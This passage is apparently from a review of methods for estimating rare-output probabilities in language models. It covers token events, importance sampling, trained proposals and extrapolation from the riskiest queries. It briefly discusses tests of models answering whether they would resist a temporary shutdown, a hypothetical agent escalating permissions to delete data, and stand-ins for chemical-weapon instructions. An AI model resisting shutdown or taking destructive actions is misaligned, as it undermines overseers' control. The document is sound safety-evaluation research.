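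The two studies rank the methods differently. Wu and Hilton found that both of their importance-sampling methods outperformed QLD. Parulekar and Liu scored the same methods without the adjustment and found that QLD had a much lower average loss than either importance-sampling method on all three models, largely because the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The adjustment may not explain the whole reversal, because Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the public code for QLD, and the correction improved QLD's results.

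Parulekar and Liu needed some true probabilities to choose the settings of GA-AMLS. They used tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which are common enough to count with little compute. Someone estimating an unknown risk could do the same if settings that work for fairly common events also work for rare ones.

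## Experiments on token events

A program can check with certainty whether an output contains a given token, so experiments on token events test how well a method samples, without grader errors. The quality of the reference probabilities depends on whether the researchers had to count occurrences, as Wu and Hilton did, or could use a shortcut, as Yang and colleagues did.

### Counting 4.3 billion inputs

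Wu and Hilton started this line of work with three small transformers, of one, two and four layers, and eight types of random input. They chose each token independently, so an English input was a series of words in no order. For each combination of model and input type, they picked 256 tokens at random from those with a measured probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, for a total of 6,144 test items. They measured these probabilities by running each combination on $2^{32}$ inputs, which gives a count for every token at once. Even so, the 24 combinations took about $10^{11}$ forward passes, which is practical only for very small models.

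Each method tested had a budget of about $2^{16}$ (65,536) forward passes. ARC remarks that naive sampling would almost never give a nonzero estimate with this budget, which is true for most of the range of token probabilities. A token with probability $10^{-7}$ has a 0.65% chance of appearing at least once, but at the top of the range, $10^{-5}$, the chance is 48%.

Two of the four methods look for inputs that produce the target token. The simpler one changes how often each token $x_i$ appears at each position $i$ of the input:

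$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the original distribution, and $s_i(x_i)$ is a gradient-based estimate of how much placing token $x_i$ at position $i$ raises the target's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The constant $T$ sets how far the proposal departs from the original. Because this method treats positions separately, it misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a logit that is high only when the last two input tokens match. The second method scores whole inputs by the target's logit and explores them with a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (2026) adds delayed acceptance to this chain, a standard technique that uses a fast test to screen out unpromising moves before running a slower one.

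The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs without finding one that produces the target token. QLD recombines parts of different activations. The other method, a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates the probability that the gap closes.

After Wu and Hilton's fitting step, both search methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the baseline, which was barely better than giving the best constant answer for every token. The position-by-position method worked better on the smaller models and the Markov chain on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens. The results varied a fair amount between input types. When Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without the fitting step, QLD beat both search methods.

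The ranking of methods on these events may not hold for failures that are much harder to find. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Such hash functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so any search would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives the right probability immediately. ARC is therefore more interested in extrapolation, even though extrapolation did worse in the experiment.

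The references are least precise for the rarest tokens, where their relative standard error is 48%. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, a perfect estimate checked against such a reference would have an average loss of roughly $0.48^2/2$, or 0.12, compared with 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low. The references are good enough to rank methods that are wrong by factors of ten, but not to distinguish a method accurate to 20% from one accurate to 40% on the rarest tokens.

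Wu and Hilton had to count the inputs that produced the target token because they ran the models at temperature 0, where each input either produces it or does not. At temperature 1, a single forward pass would have given the target's probability for that input, and averaging over inputs would have given a much more precise reference. A similar method works for longer outputs.

### The first-hit identity

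Yang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and let the model write $L$ tokens. Their main event, which they call Token Presence, is that a target token $v$ appears at least once. If $v$ appears at all, exactly one position is the first at which it does, so the indicator is a sum over positions:

$$\Phi(y) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[y_\ell = v]\;\mathbf{1}[v \text{ not among } y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1}]$$

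Once the first $\ell - 1$ tokens are fixed, the second factor is known, and the expected value of the first is the probability that the model gives $v$ as its next token. Replacing the first factor by that probability leaves the average unchanged:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1})\;\mathbf{1}[v \text{ not among } y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1}]\right]$$

In words, the chance that a token appears equals the expected sum of its next-token probabilities over the positions before it has appeared.

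Suppose the model continues "Once upon a time" with the three tokens " there was a", and the target is some other token.

| Position | Token written | Target's next-token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | " there" | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 2 | " was" | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 3 | " a" | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The raw indicator for this rollout is 0 because the target never appeared, while the shortcut gives $7 \times 10^{-9}$. If the model had written the target at position 2, the indicator would have been 1, and the shortcut would have given $5 \times 10^{-9}$, since the third term drops out. Counting is noisy because it averages many zeros with an occasional 1, whereas the shortcut averages small numbers that are mostly similar in size.

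The condition that $v$ has not yet appeared stops repetitions from inflating the result. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a run of 20 copies of $v$, summing over all positions without this condition would give about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the expected number of copies, instead of $10^{-6}$, the probability that $v$ appears.

Each forward pass gives the next-token probability of every token in the vocabulary, so the same rollout can be used for all of them. With GPT-2 Small, a 50-token rollout gives 50 lists of 50,257 probabilities, and adding up each token's probabilities across the lists gives the rollout's contribution for that token. Yang and colleagues therefore needed only one set of 1,024,000 rollouts per model and length. Generating all these references took about 3% of the forward passes in their Token Presence experiments, and training and testing the estimators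 took the rest.

The rarest tokens they report have these references:

| | GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | Gemma-2, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "ThumbnailImage" | " meio" |
| Reference probability | $3.97 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.08 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Expected appearances in the reference rollouts | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Relative standard error | 0.74% | 1.32% |
| Rollouts needed for the same error by counting | $4.6 \times 10^{12}$ | $5.3 \times 10^{12}$ |

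The improvement comes from the smaller spread of the contributions. For "ThumbnailImage", the reported error implies that the contributions of single rollouts have a standard deviation about 7.5 times their mean. For the raw indicator, the ratio would be about 16,000.

The shortcut removes the randomness of sampling the target token, but the text before it still comes from ordinary rollouts, so a context that no rollout reached contributes nothing to the estimate. Several tokens on the list, including "ThumbnailImage", "DeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", look like fragments of web-shop code. Suppose that one rollout in $10^8$ drifts into a product listing where "ThumbnailImage" has an even chance of appearing. Such rollouts would add $5 \times 10^{-9}$ to the true probability, which is more than the reference value, but a million rollouts would have a 99% chance of including none of them.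 The stated error of 0.74% would not account for the missing probability, because it is calculated from the same rollouts.

There is no sign that this happened. For "soDeliveryDate", a similar token, a trained proposal that searched for the event gave $1.29 \times 10^{-8}$, close to the reference of $1.44 \times 10^{-8}$. But that proposal could have missed the same contexts, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

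### An earlier version of the idea

The terms of the first-hit sum are hitting-time probabilities, the chances that a token first appears at a given step. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* studied how to estimate these in 2022, mostly with small networks trained on sequences such as app use, online course activity and the characters of Shakespeare's works. To estimate the probability that token $a$ first appears at step $K$, its proposal forbids $a$ for $K-1$ steps and then forces it. Each sample has the weight

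$$p(a \mid y_1,\dots,y_{K-1}) \prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\bigl(1 - p(a \mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})\bigr)$$

If $a$ is rare, the product is almost exactly 1, and the weight is nearly the same as the matching term in Yang and colleagues' sum. The main difference is that the earlier work tested this estimator, whereas Yang and colleagues use the shortcut only for the reference probabilities.

The earlier experiments needed their own reference probabilities. For $K$ up to 4 and an alphabet of at most 98 symbols, there are fewer than a million possible paths to $a$, and the exact answer is the sum of their probabilities. GPT-2's vocabulary gives about $10^{14}$ paths for $K = 4$, too many to sum. In that case, and for longer sequences from the small networks, the reference came from running the importance sampler with many more samples. On GPT-2 with $K = 4$ and around a thousand model calls, the median error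 was 13% for importance sampling and 82% for beam search, which adds up the probabilities of the likeliest paths it finds. Because the 13% compares a short run with a long run of the same method, it would not reveal an error common to both. Such an error is less of a concern here than with a trained proposal, because the sampler can still reach every path to the event and no sample can have a weight above 1. The targets were also tokens that came next in real text, and the experiment was not designed to study very rare ones.

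### Ordered and unordered sets of tokens

Yang and colleagues extend the shortcut to events that need several tokens. In an Ordered Sequence event, the targets must appear in a given order, with gaps allowed. In a Conjunctive event, all of them must appear, in any order. Each of these events is complete at one particular position, and the shortcut replaces the final draw by its probability. For $m$ targets in order, the contribution of a rollout is

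$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[\text{exactly the first } m-1 \text{ targets are complete}]\; p(v_m \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1})$$

For a Conjunctive event, each step at which exactly one target is missing contributes the probability of that target.

Consider the sequence " the", " was", " connect". If the model writes " the old king was very sad", the first four tokens contribute nothing, because " the" and " was" have not both appeared before any of them. The positions of " very" and " sad" each contribute the probability of " connect" at that position. A rollout in which " was" never appears after " the" contributes zero. The shortcut therefore removes sampling randomness only from the last step, and rollouts must still produce the earlier tokens by chance.

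This makes the references less precise, even though the events are much more common than the rarest single tokens. With 512,000 rollouts of ten tokens, the shortcut gives a relative standard error of 7.2% for the ordered version of this event, which has probability $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$, and 9.2% for the unordered version, which has probability $3.72 \times 10^{-6}$. Counting would have given 125% and 72%, respectively.

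The unordered version has the larger error despite being three times as common, probably because its last token can be common. About 81 of the 512,000 rollouts should contain " connect". If one of them also contains " was" but not yet " the", it contributes the probability of " the". If that probability is 0.05, the contribution is more than 10,000 times the average, so a few such rollouts can noticeably change the result. In the ordered version, " connect" must come last, so every contribution is small.

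The shortcut would fail for sets with more than one rare token. If two tokens each appear once in 100,000 rollouts, only about ten of the 512,000 rollouts would contain either one, and the reference would depend almost entirely on those ten.

### A retrained model as the proposal

Yang and colleagues built these references to test a method of their own, Iterative Unalignment. Its proposal is a copy of the base model with small trainable matrices added to its weights, a common way of retraining a model cheaply. At each of 300 training steps, the copy writes a batch of $B = 128$ outputs, and training adjusts the added matrices to increase

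$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl[S(y_i) - \lambda R(y_i)\bigr]$$

The guiding signal $S$ is the logarithm of the target token's probability under the proposal, averaged over all positions. On a logarithmic scale, raising a probability from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ counts as much as raising it from 0.01 to 0.1. $S$ can therefore guide training long before the token first appears, so training needs no examples of the event.

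The penalty $R$ measures how much the proposal differs from the base model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their full next-token distributions at every position. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal produces the token in only a few ways and the estimates are far too low, and if it is too strong, the token stays rare. The multiplier $\lambda$ changes automatically during training, rising when the importance weights become too uneven and falling when they are more even than necessary.

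After training, the researchers freeze the proposal, draw fresh outputs, and apply ordinary importance sampling with the raw indicator. They exclude the first-hit shortcut from the estimator because realistic failures would not have one. With the shortcut, the test would be too easy, since a million ordinary rollouts are already enough to solve it.

The token "soDeliveryDate" has a probability of $1.44 \times 10^{-8}$ of appearing in ten tokens sampled from GPT-2 Small. It appeared in 26% of the trained proposal's outputs, about 18 million times as often. Yang and colleagues' estimates were within 36% of the reference for this token and for the four others on which they also tested a Markov chain sampler.

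### Gains for single tokens

The full test covers 60 tokens at each of three lengths for GPT-2 Small and 55 tokens at one length for Gemma-2. The prompts are "Once upon a time" and "Tell me a story". The token probabilities range from about $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-3}$. The main measure is how many samples a method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. The table gives averages for tokens with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$.

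| Model and output length | Samples, naive Monte Carlo | Samples, trained proposal | Gain in samples | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | $8.73 \times 10^7$ | 349 | 250,000 | 1,750 |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 | $7.73 \times 10^7$ | 255 | 303,000 | 1,660 |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 | $9.24 \times 10^7$ | 1,103 | 84,000 | 949 |
| Gemma-2, 10 | $1.35 \times 10^8$ | 1,445 | 93,000 | roughly 2,400 |

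The last figure comes from multiplying the average sample counts by the timings that Yang and colleagues report. The two kinds of gain differ so much because training takes most of the time. For ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, training takes 213 seconds on one processor, and drawing 349 samples takes about two. The gain including training is the fair figure for a single estimate, though the gain in samples would be the relevant one if someone reused a trained proposal many times. Even with training included, the gain is large, and an estimate at 50 tokens takes 37 minutes instead of 24 days.

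For more common events, the fixed training time exceeds the time saved on sampling. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, naive Monte Carlo needs about 30,000 rollouts to reach the same accuracy. With ten-token rollouts from GPT-2 Small, this takes about 140 seconds, less than training alone. The two methods take the same time at a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-5}$.

The trained proposal needed fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo in 230 of the 235 cases, and at least 1,000 times fewer in 58% of them. Among the 80 cases with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, the median gain including training was 5,670, and the middle half of the gains ranged from 1,560 to 16,100.

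All these figures are for order-of-magnitude accuracy. The gains shrink as the accuracy requirement tightens, and the published curves stop at accuracy within a factor of about three because checking anything stricter would have taken too many ordinary samples. For the 50-token outputs in the table, the gain in samples stayed above 20,000 across that range. When a trained proposal could not reach a target within its budget, Yang and colleagues made up the shortfall with simulated naive samples, which usually understates the gain.

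The measurements are also somewhat uncertain. The 64,000 outputs drawn from each proposal are enough for 500 separate estimates of 128 samples, but only 58 of 1,103. With 58 estimates, whether 95% fall within a factor of ten of the reference depends on the worst three. The result for 128 samples is more reliable. Averaged over the 60 GPT-2 Small cases below $10^{-7}$, 95% of the 128-sample estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the reference.

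### Gains for sets of tokens

Yang and colleagues tested five sets of three tokens, each in an ordered and an unordered version, on ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. The gains below are based on the same factor-of-ten standard.

| Tokens | Probability, in order | Gain in samples | Gain including training | Probability, any order | Gain in samples | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
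| the, was, and | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 12 | 0.017 | $6.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1.8 | 0.007 |
| the, was, people | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 113 | 0.42 | $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 15 | 0.09 |
| a, the, king | $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 388 | 1.4 | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 39 | 0.23 |
| the, was, village | $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1,020 | 7.6 | $8.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 58 | 0.56 |
| the, was, connect | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2,090 | 35 | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 196 | 11 |

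A figure below 1 means that naive Monte Carlo used less compute. When training is included, the method saves compute on only four of the ten events, mostly because the others are too common to need it. The low figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the proposals work.

The gain in samples is a better guide to difficulty, and it shows that unordered sets are harder than sequences. The probability of " the", " was" and " connect" appearing in any order is similar to that of " the", " was" and " village" appearing in sequence, but the gain is about one-fifth as large. For the unordered set, the proposal has to cover all six orders of the three tokens. The guiding signals also differ. For a sequence, the signal rewards only the next token required. For an unordered set, it rewards all three tokens throughout, including any already present, which pushes the proposal to repeat tokens needlessly.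 Yang and colleagues expect that a better signal would help. They tested only five events of each kind on one small model, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the signal and how much from the number of orders.

### What token events favour

Single-token events come with an unusually good guiding signal, but some methods still perform poorly with it. Yang and colleagues gave the same signal to a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising unfinished outputs and drops others. Over ten tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$, its average efficiency was 0.87 times that of naive Monte Carlo, because repeated copying had left it with outputs descended from only a few beginnings. They also tried the cross-entropy method, which generates a batch, keeps the outputs with the best scores and trains on those. The classical version made three target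 tokens only 1.4 to 8.8 times more frequent. Yang and colleagues adapted and tuned both methods themselves, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but token events still show which methods use a good signal well.

They tested the " connect" proposal with two kinds of mismatch, a wider event and an event with extra requirements, which have different consequences. Suppose the event is that either " connect" or " promise" appears in ten tokens from GPT-2 Small. The two tokens have probabilities of $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ and $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$, respectively. An estimate from a proposal that almost never produced " promise" would typically include only the first probability, about a quarter of the total, and the omission would not be detectable from the samples.

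If the event requires " connect" and " the" together, the main problem is wasted samples, because many of the proposal's samples contain " connect" without " the" and contribute nothing. The shortage of hits is easy to see, and drawing more samples helps.

Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a signal that covers the whole event, even if it also covers other behaviour. Their example is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal for the command alone would cover every successful deletion, though it would also favour attempts that fail for lack of permission. This works only if the command is necessary. If the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, the signal would miss that route, and the estimate would probably be too low. The token experiments cannot show how often a researcher would overlook such a route, because the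 definition of the event lists the tokens that count.

Liu and colleagues point out that methods based on a trained proposal may also fail when the event's definition changes, whereas their own method can reuse the same samples and stay unbiased. This difference matters little for tokens, whose definition is fixed, but it would matter more for a failure such as "harmful advice", which researchers often redefine.

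Some of the rarest tokens may also be easy targets because their probability depends little on context. The token " RandomRedditor" has a reference probability of $1.41 \times 10^{-9}$ in 10 tokens from GPT-2 Small, $3.42 \times 10^{-9}$ in 30 and $5.42 \times 10^{-9}$ in 50. Beyond the first ten tokens, each further ten adds almost exactly $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$, which suggests that the model gives the token about the same probability at every step, more or less regardless of the text. If so, the event consists of ordinary text containing one odd token, and a proposal can cover it fairly well by raising that token's probability by the same factor everywhere. The probability of a leaked address or a harmful instruction would depend much more on the preceding text.

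Gemma-2's rare tokens include ordinary words, such as " decoration" and " utilized", each with a probability of about $10^{-8}$ of appearing in ten tokens. The gains in samples were generally smaller on Gemma-2, and the errors were larger. Yang and colleagues suggest that its larger vocabulary, of 256,000 tokens, may be responsible, but the kind of token could also matter. The reference rollouts record how much each token's probability varies between contexts, so they could help separate the two explanations. Comparing equally rare tokens within one model would show whether the method does worse on those whose probability depends more on context.

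## Experiments on fixed strings, keywords and score thresholds

It is easy to check whether a rare token has appeared, but its appearance is seldom a failure. Other experiments use events that are closer to real failures, such as a sentence that explains how to make a poison gas, or a text whose profanity score passes a cutoff. These experiments still use a fixed rule to determine whether the event occurred, so they have no grader errors. But the rule can count harmless outputs as failures and miss harmful ones, and its form determines how precise a reference probability can be.

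### Three stand-ins for dangerous instructions

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict whether a model that passes a small safety test will give dangerous instructions in a much larger deployment. They wrote 19 questions about chemical and biological agents, each with a target sentence that answers it and a keyword from that sentence. For chlorine gas, the sentence names two household products to mix, and the keyword is "bleach". A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each question. The researchers removed any query that contained the keyword, because a real attacker would not already know the answer.

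They measured how readily each query elicits the information in three ways:

| Stand-in | Cost per query | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole target sentence | One forward pass | Misses every other wording |
| Probability of the keyword, given the words before it in the sentence | One forward pass | Assumes that the model has already begun to comply |
| Share of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere | 100 to 500 sampled answers | Counts harmless mentions and misses paraphrases |

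If the target sentence is harmful, its probability is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, which could be many orders of magnitude higher. Jones and colleagues point out that the measure excludes even an answer that names the same two ingredients in the opposite order. The measure also depends on style. A model that learned to open every answer with "Certainly!" would give the target sentence a much lower probability without becoming any safer.

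The second stand-in removes most of this dependence by supplying the opening words. In a model trained to refuse, most of the sentence's improbability probably lies in those words, because that is where the model complies or declines. After that opening, "bleach" may be the obvious next word. The second stand-in therefore measures what the model has learned more than its tendency to reveal it. It is realistic for an attacker who can write the first words of the model's reply, which some services allow, but not for one who can only send a question.

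### Refusals that count and instructions that don't

Sampling whole answers comes closest to the real concern, but checking for a keyword is a crude way to judge an answer. Suppose a model replies, "I can't help with making chlorine gas. To avoid making it by accident, keep bleach away from other cleaning products." This refusal, with its sensible safety warning, counts as an occurrence of the event, while an answer that gave full instructions but called the product by a brand name would not.

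Such mismatches matter most when the real failure is rare. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 gives instructions, that 80% of those answers contain the keyword, and that one refusal in 100 includes the warning. The keyword then appears in about 1% of answers, 1,000 times as often as the instructions. Further training that eliminated the instructions would leave this figure almost unchanged. If the model instead stopped giving the warning, the figure would fall to $8 \times 10^{-6}$, which would look like a large improvement in safety. An estimator could get the keyword's probability exactly right in every case.

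Removing queries that contain the keyword helps a little, because a refusal that only repeats the question will not count. But the model can still introduce the word, and several of the 19 keywords are common, including "carbon", "flow", "red" and "reverse". A long answer could easily contain one of them without helping anybody. The targets also vary in how dangerous they are, and one only names the strain of anthrax that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used, which is a matter of historical record.

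### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

The riskiest query in a large deployment will probably be riskier than any query in a small test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's deployment simulations lose resolution when a behaviour is rare enough. Jones and colleagues instead estimate how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

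They convert each query's elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it:

$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Extending the line gives the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed, for an $n$ much larger than the test set. Converted back to probabilities, the line becomes a power law. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, then

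$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for constants $C$ and $k$ that depend on $a$ and $b$. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the probability by the same fraction. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast continues as follows:

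| Fraction of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 8 | $10^{-8}$ |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 6 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.375 | $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The ten highest scores among 1,000 queries cover only the first two rows, a tenfold range in rarity. The forecast is based on that range alone but may extend over another two or three factors of ten.

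The straight line has some theoretical support. Extreme value theory shows that the maxima of large samples from many distributions approach one of three forms. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues expect this form by analogy with the way a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used in training. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

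### Testing the forecasts on held-out queries

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts by splitting each set of 100,000 queries into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets with no queries in common. They forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set and compared it with the actual one. The probabilities of the target sentences are exact, so the scores have no sampling noise. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before assistant training. The evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000, so the largest deployment sets were 900 times the size of the smallest evaluation sets.

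When 900 queries were used to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

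Forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The paper's baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts tended to be too high, which is the safer error here, but a developer who relied on a single forecast would still have about a one in three chance of underestimating the riskiest query.

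They also used the keyword's probability after the supplied opening to forecast how many queries would exceed a high threshold, between 0.1 and 0.9, when fewer than one such query was expected in the evaluation set. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline.

The third stand-in had a more limited test. Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries, usually 100 per query. At that rate, 10,000 queries take a million sampled answers, compared with 10,000 forward passes for the target sentence. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the test was much easier. The smallest nonzero probability measurable with 100 answers is 1%, and many of the highest probabilities were above 50%, so there was little room for errors of several orders of magnitude. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than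 the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47.

All of these tests support the extrapolation. They show that the upper tail of a stand-in's probabilities is often regular enough to extend by two or three orders of magnitude when the new queries come from the same source as the old ones. They provide no evidence that the stand-in tracks harm. They also don't show whether the stand-ins agree with each other, because the sampled answers and the sentence probabilities came from different models. A useful addition would be to compute all three measures for a few hundred queries on one model and have experts read a sample of the answers. If the queries with the highest sentence probabilities were not the ones that most often produced usable instructions, an accurate forecast of sentence probabilities would be of little use for predicting how often the model gives usable instructions.

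The same limitation applies to their experiments on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown, under 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). The event was the model choosing the misaligned option, and computing its probability also takes one forward pass. The average error for the riskiest system prompt was just 0.06 orders of magnitude. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it would do in more open-ended situations.

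### Kinds of query missing from the test set

The extrapolation also assumes that the test set contains the riskiest kinds of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual format to which the model is especially vulnerable. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores will all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them will be too low even if it fits them well.

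In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat that were labeled toxic. The event was a response that began with an offensive word. Their forecasts of the highest deployment score were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the deployment set was only about eight times larger.

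This is the opposite of the bias that Jones and colleagues found, and Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps to explain both. The usual fitting procedure treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one query in 1,001 exceeds. The fraction of queries that exceed it actually varies between test sets, and its average on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. The procedure therefore treats the highest scores as more common than they typically are, which makes the forecast rise too fast. This raises forecasts for every model, whereas a kind of query missing from the test set lowers them. A tail that curves away from a straight line can raise or lower them. Jones and colleagues' queries all came from one model following one set of instructions and may well have been more uniform than real users' prompts.

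Angell and colleagues also extrapolated to unseen queries, but used an autorater to judge harm. They had 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 queries to evaluation and the rest to deployment. Nearly every request therefore has paraphrases in both sets, so the deployment set contains almost no new kinds of request. Keeping all paraphrases of a request in the same set would have been a harder and more informative test.

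### Readability and the tail of a score

A score gives an event for every possible cutoff, so it is natural to estimate its whole distribution. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* did this for TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that learned from simple children's stories. Its first score was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age that a text requires:

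$$4.71 \times \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43$$

A score of 1 corresponds to a child of five or six, and a score of 14 to a university student. Since the model is meant to write for children, a high score is a mild failure. The second score was the log-probability of the text under the model, which measures how typical the text is but is not directly related to harm.

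Ordinary sampling produces mostly typical scores. To reach the tail, the study sampled from altered distributions in which a text with score $g(y)$ is more common by a factor that grows exponentially with the score:

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\lambda g(y)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a text that scores 12 becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times more common relative to one that scores 2. The Markov chains described earlier drew 400,000 texts at each of ten increasing strengths of $\lambda$ in each direction. Each strength covers a different range of scores, and neighbouring ranges overlap. The scores that two samples share fix the scale of one relative to the other. A set of 200,000 ordinary samples ties the whole series to the original distribution. The resulting histogram extends to scores that ordinary sampling never reached.

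The only outside reference was a set of about 4.2 million ordinary completions, which used roughly as many tokens as the chains did. A score that appeared once in this set has an estimated probability of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, and a score that never appeared has an estimate of zero. The two methods can therefore be compared for fairly common scores, but not in the far tail, which the chains were used to estimate.

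For the tail, the study relied on internal checks. One compared the full estimates with those from chains half as long. Some tail estimates differed by nearly their own size, and the study concluded that they were still likely to be right to within an order of magnitude. That seems optimistic, because the difference would be just as large if the shorter chains had found almost nothing there. The chains also got stuck in repetitive texts when the bias was strong. Yang and colleagues later tested the same sampler on tokens, and it missed the rarer events entirely. That is another reason for caution, although the sampler is better suited to a smooth score like readability than to a token.

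A better reference is feasible for such a small model. Wu and Hilton used about $10^{11}$ forward passes for their token counts. The same number would generate a billion 100-token completions from TinyStories-8M and extend the reference to probabilities about 240 times smaller.

Many of the texts with extreme scores were long repetitions rather than sophisticated prose, such as a story with a character called "Trurururu" whose name runs on for dozens of syllables. Because the index depends on average word length, one very long word is enough to produce a high score. A text with 70 words, 7 sentences and an average of 4 characters per word scores 2.4. Replacing one four-letter word with a string of 150 characters raises the score to 12.2, close to university level. The model produces such texts more often than their strangeness would suggest, so their probability is worth knowing, but it is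 not the probability of writing that is too advanced for children.

The paper advises against guiding the chains directly with a yes-or-no event, because such an event gives no sign of progress until it happens. For unsafe text, it suggests using a smoother measure, such as a count of suspicious words.

### A profanity score with a cutoff

Yang and colleagues used such a word count to define an event. Their profanity classifier gives each token $u$ in the vocabulary a learned weight $\beta_u$, adds up the weights of the tokens in a text, and converts the total into a probability:

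$$f(y) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\beta_{y_\ell} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The event occurs when $f(y)$ exceeds a cutoff, such as 0.999, which requires the total inside the brackets to exceed 6.9. Several mildly profane words can together pass the cutoff even if none would alone. The classifier ignores word order, so two sentences with the same tokens get the same score, even if one is an insult and the other quotes the insult to condemn it. It can also miss a politely worded threat.

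Yang and colleagues had no faster method for this event, so they counted how often it occurred in 512,000 ordinary rollouts. The table compares the results with their reference for the rarest token on Gemma-2.

| Event | Reference probability | Occurrences in the rollouts | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity, GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | $8.59 \times 10^{-5}$ | 44 | 15.1% |
| Profanity, GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | $1.44 \times 10^{-3}$ | 737 | 3.7% |
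| Profanity, Gemma-2, 10 tokens | $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$ | 32 | 17.7% |
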